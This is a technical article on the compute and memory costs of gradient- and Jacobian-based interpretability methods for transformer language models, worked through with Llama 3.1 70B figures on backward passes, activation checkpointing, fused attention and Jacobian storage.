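# Compute costs of gradient-based interpretability methods as models grow

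## Gradients, Jacobians and attribution, and how their cost is counted

Interpretability research tries to explain why a neural network produced a given output. Many of its methods use derivatives. The researcher picks a quantity in the output, such as the score a language model gave to the word "yes", and computes how fast that quantity would change if another number in the model changed slightly. The other number may be part of the input text, part of an internal state, or a trained weight. Software for training networks already computes such derivatives automatically, so the methods are easy to apply. However, they require computation beyond running the model, and for some methods this extra computation grows much faster than the model does.

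### The transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds a vector of d numbers, the residual stream, at each token position. Much interpretability work follows the description in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). An embedding turns each token into a starting vector, and L layers then read from the stream and add their results back into it. An unembedding matrix turns the final vector into one score, or logit, for each of the V tokens in the vocabulary, and the next token depends on those scores.

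Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. If h is the stream on entry to a layer, then Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the layer's work as two additions (they omit a rescaling step, normalisation):

h′ = h + Attention(h)

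h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Each layer only adds to the vector it receives, so the final vector is the starting vector plus all of these additions. A researcher can therefore ask how much of a logit came from one layer, or from one of the many attention heads that work in parallel. But what layer 40 adds depends on what layers 1 to 39 added, so layer 10's term in the sum doesn't show what would happen without layer 10. To find that out, the researcher has to rerun the model with the layer changed, or estimate the result from derivatives.

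A forward pass runs the model once from input tokens to scores. A backward pass starts from one chosen output quantity and applies the chain rule through the layers in reverse order, which gives the derivative of that quantity with respect to every internal state.

### A worked example with two inputs and two outputs

The function f(x, y) = (xy, x + 3y) has outputs 10 and 17 at x = 2 and y = 5. Computing these outputs is the forward pass. Raising x by 0.01 changes them to 10.05 and 17.01, so the first output changes five times as fast as x and the second changes at the same rate as x. Raising y by 0.01 instead gives rates of 2 and 3.

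| | Change per unit of x | Change per unit of y |
|---|---|---|
| First output, xy | 5 | 2 |
| Second output, x + 3y | 1 | 3 |

These four numbers form the Jacobian of f at that point, the matrix of all first derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs. The top row, (5, 2), is the gradient of the first output. The left column, (5, 1), gives the rate at which each output changes with x.

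Software can compute a row or a column without building the whole matrix. A Jacobian-vector product takes a nudge to the inputs and calculates how every output responds, so the nudge (1, 0) produces the column (5, 1). A vector-Jacobian product takes a weighting of the outputs and calculates how sensitive the weighted sum is to every input. The weighting (1, 0) produces the row (5, 2), and the weighting (1, 1) produces (6, 5), the gradient of the sum of the two outputs. A backward pass computes a vector-Jacobian product. *You Only Linearize Once* (2022), a paper on automatic differentiation, defines the gradient as the special case of this product in which the function has a single output.

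Whether a Jacobian is built by columns or by rows matters little for a two-by-two matrix, but a great deal when a function has a billion inputs and one output. According to the documentation of JAX, a widely used differentiation library, building the matrix column by column takes one call per input, and each call uses about as much compute as evaluating the function. A single backward pass gives the matrix's only row at once, using at most a constant multiple of the compute needed to evaluate the function. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) calls this result "one of the pillars of modern machine learning".

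Such derivatives can be used for attribution, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines as the decomposition of one prediction into a contribution from each input feature. With language models, researchers also assign contributions to internal components and to training examples. A simple method multiplies each input by its derivative. For the output xy at x = 2 and y = 5, it assigns 2 × 5 = 10 to x and 5 × 2 = 10 to y. Setting either input to zero does lower the output by 10, but the two scores add up to 20, while setting both inputs to zero lowers the output by only 10. The mismatch arises because the inputs interact, and a first-order estimate has no term for interactions.

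### Counting operations

Compute is usually measured in floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication. In a matrix multiplication, each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a forward pass through a model with N active parameters takes about 2N operations per token. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) set out this rule in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, and *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) still uses it.

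Kaplan and colleagues also expressed N in terms of the model's depth L and width d. In a standard layer, attention has four d × d matrices, and the MLP has two d × 4d matrices. That makes 12d² weights per layer and N ≈ 12Ld² for all the layers, leaving out the vocabulary matrices. Doubling the depth doubles the compute for a forward pass, and doubling the width quadruples it.

Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2024, is convenient for example calculations because its dimensions are public and it is dense, meaning that every token passes through all of its layers' weights. It is no longer near the frontier. *Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment* (2026) lists its 80 layers, its width of 8,192 and its maximum context of 128K tokens. *Training LLaMA 3 on TPUs*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's 2025 online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, gives the exact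 vocabulary size.

| Symbol | Meaning | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| N | Parameters in use for each token | 70 billion |
| L | Layers | 80 |
| d | Width of the residual stream | 8,192 |
| V | Tokens in the vocabulary | 128,256 |
| T | Tokens in the context | Up to about 128,000 |
| P | Prompts a method runs over | Depends on the method |

The formula 12Ld² gives 64.4 billion parameters for this shape. How To Scale Your Model adds up the actual matrices and gets 70.4 billion: 56.3 billion in the MLPs, 12 billion in attention and 2.1 billion for the vocabulary. About 2 billion of the gap is the vocabulary, which the formula leaves out. The other 4 billion arise because each Llama layer has 12.75d² weights rather than the formula's 12d². Its MLP uses three matrices of size d × 3.5d, and its attention heads share some of their weights.

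By the 2N rule, then, one token costs about 140 billion operations and a prompt of 1,000 tokens costs 140 trillion.

Forward-pass compute also depends on vocabulary size and context length. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) gives the number of forward-pass operations per token as 2N + 2LTd + 2Vd, where N excludes the vocabulary parameters. For Llama 3.1 70B, the unembedding term, 2Vd, is 2.1 billion operations, about 1.5% of the total, and the 70 billion parameter count already includes the unembedding parameters. The context term, 2LTd, counts the operations for comparing each token with the others in attention. It adds under 1% at 1,000 tokens, but at 128,000 tokens it reaches about 168 billion operations, more than 2N.

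Sources disagree about the context length at which attention starts to dominate the computation, mostly because they count pairs of positions differently. The formula of Kaplan and colleagues puts the crossover at T = 12d, or about 98,000 tokens at Llama's width. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* puts it at 8d, about 65,000 tokens, because it counts every pair (and assumes somewhat larger MLPs). *CWM* (2025), the technical report on an open-weight coding model, counts half the pairs, since each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, and gets the same term as Kaplan. By either count, 2N is a good estimate for short prompts but misses more than half the work at Llama's full context.

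N must also count only the parameters in use. Each layer of a mixture-of-experts model contains many alternative MLPs and sends each token through a few of them. *GGUF-Metadata Prediction of Single-Sequence llama.cpp Throughput Across Three Systems* (2026) lists a model with 116.8 billion parameters, 5.7 billion of them active for each token. Its forward pass takes about 11.4 billion operations per token, roughly a twelfth of Llama's, although its weights take up more memory at the same precision.

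### How often a cost recurs

The total compute an interpretability method uses is the compute per run times the number of runs, and methods differ far more in the number of runs than in compute per run. Whether a method can be used while a model serves users depends largely on what triggers a new run.

Some methods do most of their computation once per model. The Jacobian lens, from Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, averages Jacobians over P = 1,000 prompts to get one d × d matrix per layer, which researchers can then apply to any later prompt. Fitting these matrices may take a lot of compute, but the amount doesn't grow with later use. *Anthropic's J-Lens* (2026), a research engineer's compute analysis on LessWrong, calls reading the lens "nearly free" during text generation, provided the monitor tracks a small dictionary of words.

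Scoring input tokens by their effect on one chosen logit takes a forward pass and a backward pass for each new prompt, so total compute grows with the number of prompts.

Other methods must be run again for every output token. Barez and colleagues point out that most techniques for finding circuits, the chains of internal steps behind a behaviour, explain how a model produces one specific token. An answer of 1,000 tokens would need 1,000 such explanations. Barez and colleagues add that it remains hard to summarise a computation that unfolds over many tokens.

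Running the model again for every component takes the most compute. To measure exactly what an attention head contributes, a researcher replaces its output and reruns the model. Llama 3.1 70B has 64 heads in each of its 80 layers, plus 80 MLPs, which makes 5,200 components. Testing each of them on one prompt takes 5,200 forward passes, so a company that did this for every request would use 5,200 times as much compute on the tests as on processing the prompts.

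The last two patterns resemble the columns and rows of the Jacobian. Rerunning the model with one component changed shows how that component affects every output score, as a column does, although the rerun measures a full replacement and a column describes a tiny change. A backward pass estimates how every component affects one output, as a row does. Gradients are attractive when there are thousands of possible causes and one effect to explain, but they lose that advantage when someone wants every token in a long answer explained.

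### Fidelity

An estimate that takes little compute is useful only if it is accurate. Fidelity is how closely an approximate attribution matches the effect that researchers measure when they change the model's input or internals. In the two-input example, the gradient scores had perfect fidelity for removing one input but were off by a factor of two for removing both. Transformers contain many products like xy. Attention multiplies values by weights that also depend on the input, and Llama's MLPs multiply two intermediate vectors together.

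There is good reason to test the fidelity of attribution methods. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 would mean identical rankings, and 0 no relation). Some of that disagreement is legitimate, because methods use different definitions of a feature's absence and so measure different things. Barez and colleagues also note that researchers have found some attribution methods insensitive to the model's parameters. This is harder to excuse, because an explanation that stays the same when the parameters change cannot explain what those parameters do.

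A researcher who removes a head's output must replace it with something, such as zeros, an average, or the output from another prompt. The measured "true" effect can depend on the replacement, so a fidelity score applies only to the kind of replacement used.

### Counts, timings, tests and deployments

Anyone who knows L, d and V can calculate operation counts, even for a model they cannot run. These counts omit the time that chips spend waiting for data or for each other. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta reached 38–43% of the hardware's peak speed when training its 405-billion-parameter model on up to 16,384 GPUs. Even after careful tuning, training therefore took more than twice as long as the operation count would imply at peak speed. Interpretability research code is rarely tuned as carefully and may well run at a lower percentage of peak speed.

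Published timings include these delays, but each timing comes from a single combination of model, machine and software. A slowdown measured on a 2-billion-parameter model may not hold for a 70-billion-parameter one, particularly if the larger model must be split across several chips.

Counts and timings don't measure an approximation's fidelity. To measure it, researchers run controlled tests that compare the approximation with the exact answer. The exact answer requires most of the compute, so these tests tend to use small models or a limited set of components, and any conclusion about frontier models involves some extrapolation.

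Deployed systems provide the most direct evidence of which methods are affordable. If a company runs a method on live traffic, it can evidently afford to. A method's absence from a product is much weaker evidence that the method is too expensive, because companies disclose little about their monitoring and may have left it out because it was inaccurate or because something simpler worked as well.

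## The compute and memory needed for one gradient

A backward pass takes at most a constant multiple of the compute needed to evaluate the function, a result known as the cheap gradient principle. *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?* (Griewank, 2012) quotes the optimisation researcher Philip Wolfe, who said in 1982 that computing a function together with its gradient usually takes about 1.5 times as much compute as the function alone. Wolfe called it a common misconception that this multiple grows with the number of inputs.

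Measuring derivatives by nudging each input in turn takes about one forward pass per input, which would mean about 70 billion passes for the weights of Llama 3.1 70B. The results would also be inexact. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the mathematician Yurii Nesterov's work, explains that a very small nudge magnifies rounding error and a larger one makes the slope less accurate. A backward pass avoids both the repeated forward passes and these errors.

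### Why one gradient is cheap

The survey illustrates the principle with a product of n numbers. For 2 × 3 × 5 × 7, the forward computation uses three multiplications and produces 6, 30 and 210. The backward computation starts from the last step, 30 × 7, where the derivative of the result is 30 with respect to 7 and 7 with respect to the intermediate value 30. The step before was 6 × 5, so the derivative is 7 × 6 = 42 with respect to 5 and 7 × 5 = 35 with respect to 6. The first step was 2 × 3, so the derivative is 35 × 2 = 70 with respect to 3 and 35 × 3 = 105 with respect to 2.

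The whole gradient, (105, 70, 42, 30), took four more multiplications. With 1,000 numbers, the product takes 999 multiplications and the backward computation another 1,996. Computing the 1,000 derivatives separately would take almost a million, because each one is a product of 999 numbers. The backward computation needs far fewer because it reuses each intermediate result in all the earlier steps that depend on it.

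The general proof works the same way. Any program that computes a number is a sequence of elementary steps, such as additions, multiplications and exponentials, and each step has only a few arguments. For each argument of each step, the backward computation does one multiplication, one addition and a small calculation of the local derivative. The total work is therefore at most a constant times the number of steps, regardless of how many inputs the program has.

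The constant depends on what one counts. Baur and Strassen (1983) proved in *The Complexity of Partial Derivatives* that, for functions built from the four arithmetic operations, computing a function and all its partial derivatives together takes at most three times as many multiplications and divisions as computing the function alone. Counting every operation raises the limit to four times. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* states the theorem with a factor of five, for the size of the smallest arithmetic circuit that computes the gradient of a polynomial.

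The principle covers only one output, and a full Jacobian can need a separate backward pass for each output. It also requires access to the program's steps, which a researcher who can only send text to a model and read the reply doesn't have. Gradient methods are therefore mostly limited to a model's developer and people who hold its weights. Steps without a derivative at some points, such as taking the larger of two numbers, are less of an obstacle, because *On the complexity of nonsmooth automatic differentiation* (2022) extends the constant-multiple bound to programs that contain them.

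### The work in one layer

Nearly all of a transformer's arithmetic is matrix multiplication, so it is possible to work out the constant for a transformer directly. Suppose a layer multiplies a vector x by a weight matrix W with m rows and n columns to get y = Wx. This takes 2mn operations per token. The backward pass arrives with g, the gradient of the chosen output with respect to y, and there are two things it can compute from g:

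- the gradient with respect to x, which is Wᵀg and takes another 2mn operations;
- the gradient with respect to W, which multiplies every entry of g by every entry of x and adds up the results over all tokens, for another 2mn.

The backward pass always needs the gradient with respect to x, because the calculation for the previous layer starts from it. It needs the gradient with respect to W only for measuring how the weights affect the output. Training uses both gradients, but most interpretability methods study internal states or input tokens and need only the gradient with respect to x.

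Each Llama layer has 12.75d² weights, or about 856 million. For each token, the forward pass through a layer takes 1.7 billion operations, the activation gradients take another 1.7 billion, and the weight gradients, if wanted, take a further 1.7 billion. Over the whole model, the forward pass takes 2N operations per token, and the backward pass takes 2N for activation gradients alone or 4N with weight gradients included. For a 1,000-token prompt, the forward pass takes 140 trillion operations. Activation gradients raise the total to 280 trillion, and weight gradients raise it to 420 trillion.

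Attention doesn't follow this pattern. For each token, every attention head computes a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the keys of earlier tokens to get a set of weights, then takes the weighted sum of their values. Both steps multiply activations by other activations, so both factors need gradients even when the model's weights don't. The forward pass has two of these matrix products. The backward pass has four, plus a fifth in most software, which repeats the first forward product to save memory. Attention therefore takes about 2.5 times as much compute in the backward pass as in the forward pass, with or without weight gradients.

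For Llama 3.1 70B, the counts in billions of operations per token are as follows.

| Context length | Forward pass | Activation-only backward pass | Full backward pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 141 | 143 | 283 |
| 10,000 tokens | 153 | 173 | 313 |
| 128,000 tokens | 308 | 559 | 699 |

An activation-only backward pass takes about as much compute as a forward pass at 1,000 tokens, and this approximation is still reasonably good at 10,000. At Llama's full context, the backward pass takes 1.8 times as much compute as the forward pass.

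### Growth with depth, width and context

The time to compute a gradient grows in proportion to the model's depth, as it does for a forward pass. The backward pass can save time by stopping at the earliest layer of interest. In an 80-layer Llama model, computing gradients for only layers 41 to 80 takes half the backward work of computing them for every layer, and the software doesn't need to store anything from the first 40 layers for the backward pass.

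Doubling the width quadruples the matrix work but only doubles the attention term. Doubling the context doubles the matrix work for the prompt and quadruples the attention term. A forward and backward pass through Llama takes about 3.3 quadrillion operations for a 10,000-token prompt. A 128,000-token prompt is 12.8 times as long and takes about 111 quadrillion operations, or 34 times as many.

All of this is within the means of anyone who can already run the model on such prompts. Memory is usually the tighter limit.

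### What the software has to keep in memory

In the product example, the forward computation produced the intermediate values 6 and then 30, which had to be stored until the backward computation used them in reverse order. Griewank points out that, in general, the simplest approach saves something for every operation, so memory grows with the length of the computation.

Transformers need less memory per operation, because multiplying by a matrix with mn weights only requires saving the n input numbers. For each token, a Llama layer performs 1.7 billion operations but saves only around 280 kilobytes. This is also why activation memory grows in proportion to width, while compute grows with the square of width.

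The figure of 280 kilobytes comes from the count in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues, 2022), which is the usual one for training. The count assumes 16-bit numbers, which take two bytes each, and an MLP with an inner width of 4d. The table lists the count for one layer, in multiples of d bytes per token. Its last column follows from the two gradients described above.

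| Saved values | Bytes per token, ÷ d | Needed for activation gradients? |
|---|---|---|
| Shared input to the query, key and value matrices | 2 | No |
| Queries and keys | 4 | Yes |
| Values | 2 | Yes |
| Attention output, the input to the next matrix | 2 | Yes, with fused attention |
| Input to the first MLP matrix | 2 | No |
| Input to the MLP's nonlinear function | 8 | Yes |
| Input to the second MLP matrix | 8 | No |
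| Inputs to the two normalisation steps | 4 | Yes |
| Two dropout masks | 2 | No |
| Total | 34 | 20 |

Dropout randomly sets some values to zero during training, and researchers switch it off when they analyse a model. The other entries marked "No" are inputs to weight matrices. The gradient with respect to W uses x, but the gradient with respect to x uses only W and g, so the software can discard x if the researcher has marked the weights as fixed. By this count, skipping weight gradients saves about 40% of the activation memory and half of the backward arithmetic.

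A 10,000-token prompt on Llama 3.1 70B gives the following totals. Here a is the number of attention heads, 64.

| Contents of memory | Formula in bytes | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Key-value cache, for serving | 4 × 1,024 × T × L | 3.3 GB |
| Full table of logits in 32-bit | 4TV | 5.1 GB |
| One residual-stream vector per token per layer | 2TdL | 13.1 GB |
| Activations for activation gradients only | 20TdL | 131 GB |
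| The model's weights | 2N | 140 GB |
| Activations by the training count | 34TdL | 223 GB |
| Attention tables, if stored | 5aT²L | 2,560 GB |

A serving engine keeps a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to reprocess the prompt for every new token. In each layer, Llama's 64 heads share eight sets of keys and values, each 128 numbers long, which makes 1,024 numbers for the keys and 1,024 for the values. At two bytes per number over 80 layers, the cache takes up 328 kilobytes per token. The engine can discard everything else in a layer once the next layer has its input. By the training count, a gradient needs 68 times as much memory per token as this cache, and above about 6,300 tokens its activations take up more memory than the model's weights.

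The 223 GB figure is a conventional estimate based on the layers Korthikanti and colleagues counted, which differ from Llama's. Two later counts use Llama-style layers. *BROS* (2026) leaves out normalisation and finds 15Td saved values per layer, equivalent to 197 GB here. *Mixture-of-Channels* (2025) includes normalisation and finds about 20.7Td values, or 271 GB, more than half of it in the MLP. Both assume an MLP about 2.7 times as wide as the residual stream, but Llama 3.1 70B's is 3.5 times as wide. Adjusting the *Mixture-of-Channels* count for this gives roughly 300 GB, so the usual formula is probably a little low for this model but of the right order of magnitude. Leaving out weight gradients would also save a somewhat smaller proportion of the memory, because Llama's MLP multiplies two intermediate vectors together and both are needed to compute activation gradients.

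### Fused attention

The largest entry in the table, 2,560 GB, is also the easiest to remove. In a simple implementation, each head builds a matrix with a weight for every pair of tokens, and the software saves several versions of it for the backward pass. Korthikanti and colleagues put the memory for these matrices at 5aT² bytes per layer, which is 32 GB for each Llama layer at 10,000 tokens. The matrices take more memory than everything else in the layer once the prompt is longer than about 870 tokens.

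Fused attention never stores the full table. It loads a block of queries with a block of keys and values, computes their attention scores, adds the result to a running output and discards the scores. After the last block, it saves the output and one normalising number per head for each token. In the backward pass, it loads the blocks again, recomputes the scores and uses the saved numbers to recover the weights. In *Untied Ulysses*, Ghadia, Abraham and colleagues (2026) count two bytes for each normalising number, or about 1.3 MB per Llama layer instead of the 32 GB.

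Recomputing the tables requires the fifth matrix product mentioned earlier, which adds about a quarter to the arithmetic in attention's backward pass. Fused attention is still usually faster than the simple version, because moving such large tables in and out of memory takes longer than recomputing them. The best-known implementation, FlashAttention, dates from 2022 and is now routine in training.

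A researcher who wants the gradient with respect to the attention weights, to see which token-to-token links mattered, needs the table that fused attention avoids building. They therefore have to use the slower implementation, at least for the layers under study.

*Activation-Efficient Fine-Tuning via Sequence-Compressed Low-Rank Subspaces* (2026) notes that the software must still keep hidden states for each layer with any attention implementation, so activation memory grows at least in proportion to context length, width and depth. The MLPs account for the other large part of activation memory, as *BitSparse* (2026) also observes.

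### Activation checkpointing

Activation checkpointing extends recomputing to the whole layer. During the forward pass, the software saves only the residual stream on entry to each layer, which is the 13.1 GB in the table. The backward pass starts at layer 80. The software runs that layer forward again from its saved input, which recreates all its activations (about 2.8 GB by the training count), then computes the gradients and frees the memory. It repeats this for each earlier layer. Activation memory peaks at around 16 GB instead of 223 GB.

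Saving the input of every second layer would lower the peak to about 12 GB. Wider gaps wouldn't lower it further for Llama, because the software must hold the activations of all the layers between two checkpoints at once, and one layer's activations take 17 times as much memory as its input. Griewank describes schemes with checkpoints at several levels, in which memory and time need only grow with the logarithm of the length of the computation. Few people need such schemes for a model of 80 layers.

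Checkpointing requires one extra forward pass, or 2N operations per token. In training, this raises the total from 6N to 8N, an increase of a third. Measurements are consistent with this. Korthikanti and colleagues saw training take 30–40% longer, and NVIDIA's *Activation Recomputation*, a page of its software documentation, gives 30% more computation per layer. For an activation-only gradient, the same extra pass raises the total from 4N to 6N, an increase of half.

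Most of this extra time is often avoidable. Korthikanti and colleagues proposed recomputing only the parts of attention that use a lot of memory but little arithmetic. Together with a better way of dividing activations between chips, this cut activation memory to a fifth and removed over 90% of the extra time.

Large models have to be split between GPUs because their weights don't fit on one. Splitting each layer's matrices over eight GPUs reduces activation memory per GPU by less than a factor of eight, because 10Td of the 34Td bytes per layer belong to steps, such as normalisation, that each GPU repeats in full. Every GPU therefore still holds 85 GB of activations at 10,000 tokens. Dividing the tokens between GPUs for those steps as well reduces this to 28 GB.

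Another option is to move saved values to the computer's main memory and fetch them back when the backward pass needs them. Transfers take time, so this works best when the chip has enough computation to do meanwhile. Ghadia and colleagues combined this method with checkpointing, fused attention and a scheme that processes a few attention heads at a time. They trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on sequences of 5 million tokens using a single server with eight GPUs. Training must also store weight gradients and optimiser state, so a gradient for interpretability should fit in memory wherever training does. It may still take a long time at that length because attention compute grows with the square of the sequence length.

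### The table of logits

With checkpointing, the output scores (logits) can become the largest temporary item in memory. A full table of logits for 128,256 vocabulary tokens at each of 10,000 positions takes 5.1 GB at four bytes per logit. Training software usually also holds a table of log probabilities of the same size, which brings the total to 10.3 GB.

Ghadia and colleagues found that this stage needs the most memory in long-context training. They assumed a vocabulary about 30 times the model's width, which gives a peak of 240Td bytes, compared with 25Td in an MLP and 16Td in attention. In Llama 3.1 70B the vocabulary is only 16 times the width, so the peak is about 125Td bytes. The problem eases as models get wider, unless their vocabularies grow too.

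Many interpretability questions don't require the full table of logits. The logit for "yes" at the last position is the dot product of one residual-stream vector and the 8,192 unembedding weights for that token. Computing it takes 16,384 operations, compared with 21 trillion for the full table. If the researcher wants the probability of "yes" instead, the software must compute every logit at that position, because the probability depends on all of them. Those logits take up only half a megabyte. Standard model code often computes logits at every position unless the researcher configures it otherwise.

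Some methods do need a score, such as the model's average loss over a document, that depends on every position. The software can work through the document in chunks of, say, 1,000 tokens. For each chunk it computes the logits, the loss and the gradient with respect to the final residual-stream vectors, then discards the logits before starting the next chunk. This reduces the memory for the two tables from 10.3 GB to 1 GB without repeating any arithmetic.

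It can also divide the vocabulary into chunks. A first pass over the chunks computes the normalising sum for each position, and a second pass recomputes the logits to get their gradients. Recomputing them repeats the unembedding multiplication once, which adds about 1.5% to the compute for a forward pass.

### A measured example

Published memory figures for attribution on language models are less common than formulas. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report one in *Static Gradient Attribution Underperforms a Density-Matched Random Mask on Loss-Based Forgetting*, which is about choosing which parameters to update when a model learns new tasks. They scored all 3.1 billion parameters of Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model, by gradient size, and memory use peaked at 13.8 GB.

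Sun and colleagues attribute about 90% of the peak memory to two equal parts, 6.23 GB for the weights and 6.23 GB for a buffer holding one gradient value per weight. They calculated these sizes rather than measuring them separately, but the sizes are plausible because 3.1 billion 16-bit numbers take about 6.2 GB. The remaining 1.3 GB or so of the peak is for activations and everything else.

A scoring method that needs only forward passes used at most 7.4 GB of memory on the same model. It finished in 12.1 seconds, while the gradient method took 584.9 seconds. This 48-fold gap is far larger than the cheap gradient principle allows for a backward pass. Something other than the backward pass must account for most of it, but Sun and colleagues don't break down the time.

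The memory result depends on computing a gradient for every weight. In their main experiments, Sun and colleagues scored only 29.9 million parameters in small add-on matrices, compressed the model's own weights to four bits, and used checkpointing. Attribution needed about 0.73 GB beyond the model, for texts of up to 512 tokens. An earlier run without checkpointing needed 3.7 GB, but it used texts of up to 1,024 tokens, so the difference isn't due to checkpointing alone.

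On Llama 3.1 70B, storing a gradient for every weight would take a 140 GB buffer on top of the 140 GB of weights, before counting activations. Methods that compare training examples by their separate weight gradients would need another 140 GB for each example they stored uncompressed. An activation-only backward pass doesn't need this buffer, and keeping the gradient at every layer's residual stream for a 10,000-token prompt adds only 13 GB.

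## The compute and memory needed for a full Jacobian

A gradient describes how one output number, such as the logit for "yes", responds to changes inside the model. Some methods require a Jacobian, which describes how one whole vector depends on another, such as how the final residual stream would respond to any change in the stream at layer 40. In Llama 3.1 70B, both of these vectors have 8,192 numbers, so the Jacobian has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, and a single pass can't compute all of it.

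### Building the matrix by rows or by columns

Each backward pass starts from one number in the final vector and returns one row of the Jacobian, so the full matrix takes d = 8,192 backward passes. The forward pass runs only once if the software keeps its activations in memory. Forward-mode differentiation builds the matrix by columns instead. Each pass tracks the effect of a small change in one input number through the layers, alongside the normal computation, so this method also takes d passes.

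Because the matrix is square, forward and backward mode need the same number of passes, and the choice between them depends on what else the researcher wants. Each backward pass goes through every earlier layer and token position, so the same 8,192 passes also give the Jacobians from all those layers and positions to the chosen final vector. Forward-mode passes start from one layer and position and give its effect on every later one. They use less memory because the software can discard each layer's activations after computing the next. The Jacobian lens relates every layer to the last, and *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes computing it with backward passes.

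On a 1,000-token prompt, each pass takes about 140 trillion operations. The full set of passes takes 1.15 × 10¹⁸ operations, as many as running the model on 8,192 prompts of that length. Eight GPUs, each sustaining 400 trillion operations per second, would need about six minutes.

The Jacobian takes far less compute to calculate if both vectors belong to the last token. Nothing at the last position can affect earlier positions, so the software can reuse the cached keys and values for the rest of the prompt and process one token per pass. All 8,192 passes then take about as much compute as processing 8,192 tokens, or roughly eight of these prompts. However, the resulting matrix doesn't show how the earlier tokens influenced the output.

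### The number of entries

The Jacobian for one pair of positions has d² entries and fits easily on a laptop. Storage becomes a problem when a researcher wants Jacobians for many positions at once. The table gives sizes for Llama 3.1 70B on a 1,000-token prompt, at two bytes per entry.

| From | To | Entries | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one position | Final stream, one position | d² | 134 MB |
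| One layer, one position | All logits, one position | Vd | 2.1 GB |
| All 80 layers, one position | Final stream, one position | Ld² | 10.7 GB |
| One layer, all positions | Final stream, one position | Td² | 134 GB |
| One layer, all positions | Final stream, all positions | (Td)² | 134 TB |

About half of the 134 TB is zeros, because later tokens cannot affect earlier ones, but 67 TB is still far more than a server's GPUs can hold. The size grows with the square of the prompt length, so at 128,000 tokens the full matrix would need 2.2 exabytes. Memory is a problem for small models too. *SCALAR* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability tools on toy language models, calculates that the Jacobian of GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with a width of only 768, has about 600 billion entries at 1,024 tokens and needs about 2.25 TB.

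Some parts of a model have much simpler Jacobians. An activation function acts on each number separately, so its Jacobian is zero everywhere except on the diagonal, and *SCALAR* puts the storage for GPT-2 small at 3 MB. An MLP treats each position separately, so its Jacobian has no nonzero entries linking one position to another, whereas attention's Jacobian has neither pattern of zeros.

### Vocabulary size and the final normalisation

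Researchers usually want to know the effect on words rather than on the 8,192 coordinates of the final stream. The unembedding is a fixed matrix, and the Jacobian of multiplication by a fixed matrix is the matrix itself. By the chain rule, the logits' Jacobian is therefore the unembedding matrix multiplied by the final stream's Jacobian. This avoids starting a backward pass from every logit, which would take V = 128,256 passes, about 16 times the d = 8,192 needed for the final stream.

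That multiplication takes 2Vd² operations, or 17 trillion, which is about an eighth of a forward pass on 1,000 tokens, so a larger vocabulary adds very little compute to a full Jacobian. Each of the full Jacobian's 128,256 rows is a weighted sum of the same 8,192 rows. A researcher can therefore store only the 134 MB matrix of those 8,192 rows, without losing information, and compute the row for "yes" or any other word when needed.

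There is one complication. Before the unembedding, Llama divides the final vector x by S, the root-mean-square size of its entries, and this division isn't linear. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, a study that applies chaos theory to language models, write out its Jacobian:

(1/S) × (I − xxᵀ/‖x‖²)

Here I is the identity matrix and ‖x‖ is the length of x. The formula shrinks a nudge by a factor of S and removes the part that points along x. For example, if the final vector were (3, 4), a nudge of (0.3, 0.4) would make it 10% longer without changing its direction. The division would cancel the extra length, so no logit would change, but applying the unembedding directly to the nudge would wrongly give nonzero changes for some logits.

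On a single prompt x is known, so the software can apply the formula to the stored matrix before the unembedding, and the logits' Jacobian remains exact. This takes a few hundred million operations, a negligible amount. (Llama also multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant after the division, which the software can merge into the unembedding.)

No single correction is right for every prompt in an average, because each prompt has its own x. The Jacobian lens averages the Jacobians of the final stream before normalisation. To read an internal state, it multiplies the state by the average matrix, normalises the result and applies the unembedding. Its word scores are therefore not averages of the exact logit derivatives.

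### Growth with width and depth

By the rule of 12d² weights per layer, each pass takes about 24Ld² operations per token. With d passes, the total is

24Ld² × d = 24Ld³ operations per token.

Doubling a model's depth doubles the compute needed for a full Jacobian. Doubling its width multiplies the compute by eight, because each pass takes four times as much and there are twice as many passes. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and a width of 4,096. The 70B model has 2.5 times as many layers and is twice as wide, so its Jacobian takes 2.5 × 8 = 20 times as much compute, although it has only about nine times as many parameters. Attention adds a term proportional to LTd², where L is the number of layers, T is the prompt length and d is the width. This term matters for long prompts.

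Developers usually increase width and depth together. If depth grows in proportion to the width d, the parameter count grows as d³ and the compute for a full Jacobian grows as d⁴, so a model with eight times as many parameters needs 16 times as much compute for its Jacobian. A mixture-of-experts design lowers the compute for each pass, but the number of passes still equals the width.

### Using products instead of the matrix

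Many questions don't require the full Jacobian. To find the first-order effect of one change u, a researcher needs only the Jacobian-vector product Ju, which takes one forward-mode pass regardless of width.

Some software handles backward passes better than forward-mode ones, but two backward differentiations can produce the same Jacobian-vector product. This method is called the double-backward construction. In the earlier two-by-two example, the Jacobian J has rows (5, 2) and (1, 3). A backward pass with output weights w₁ and w₂ gives the vector (5w₁ + w₂, 2w₁ + 3w₂). If the change of interest is u = (1, 0), the dot product of this vector with u is 5w₁ + w₂. Differentiating that result with respect to w₁ and w₂ gives the column (5, 1), which is Ju.

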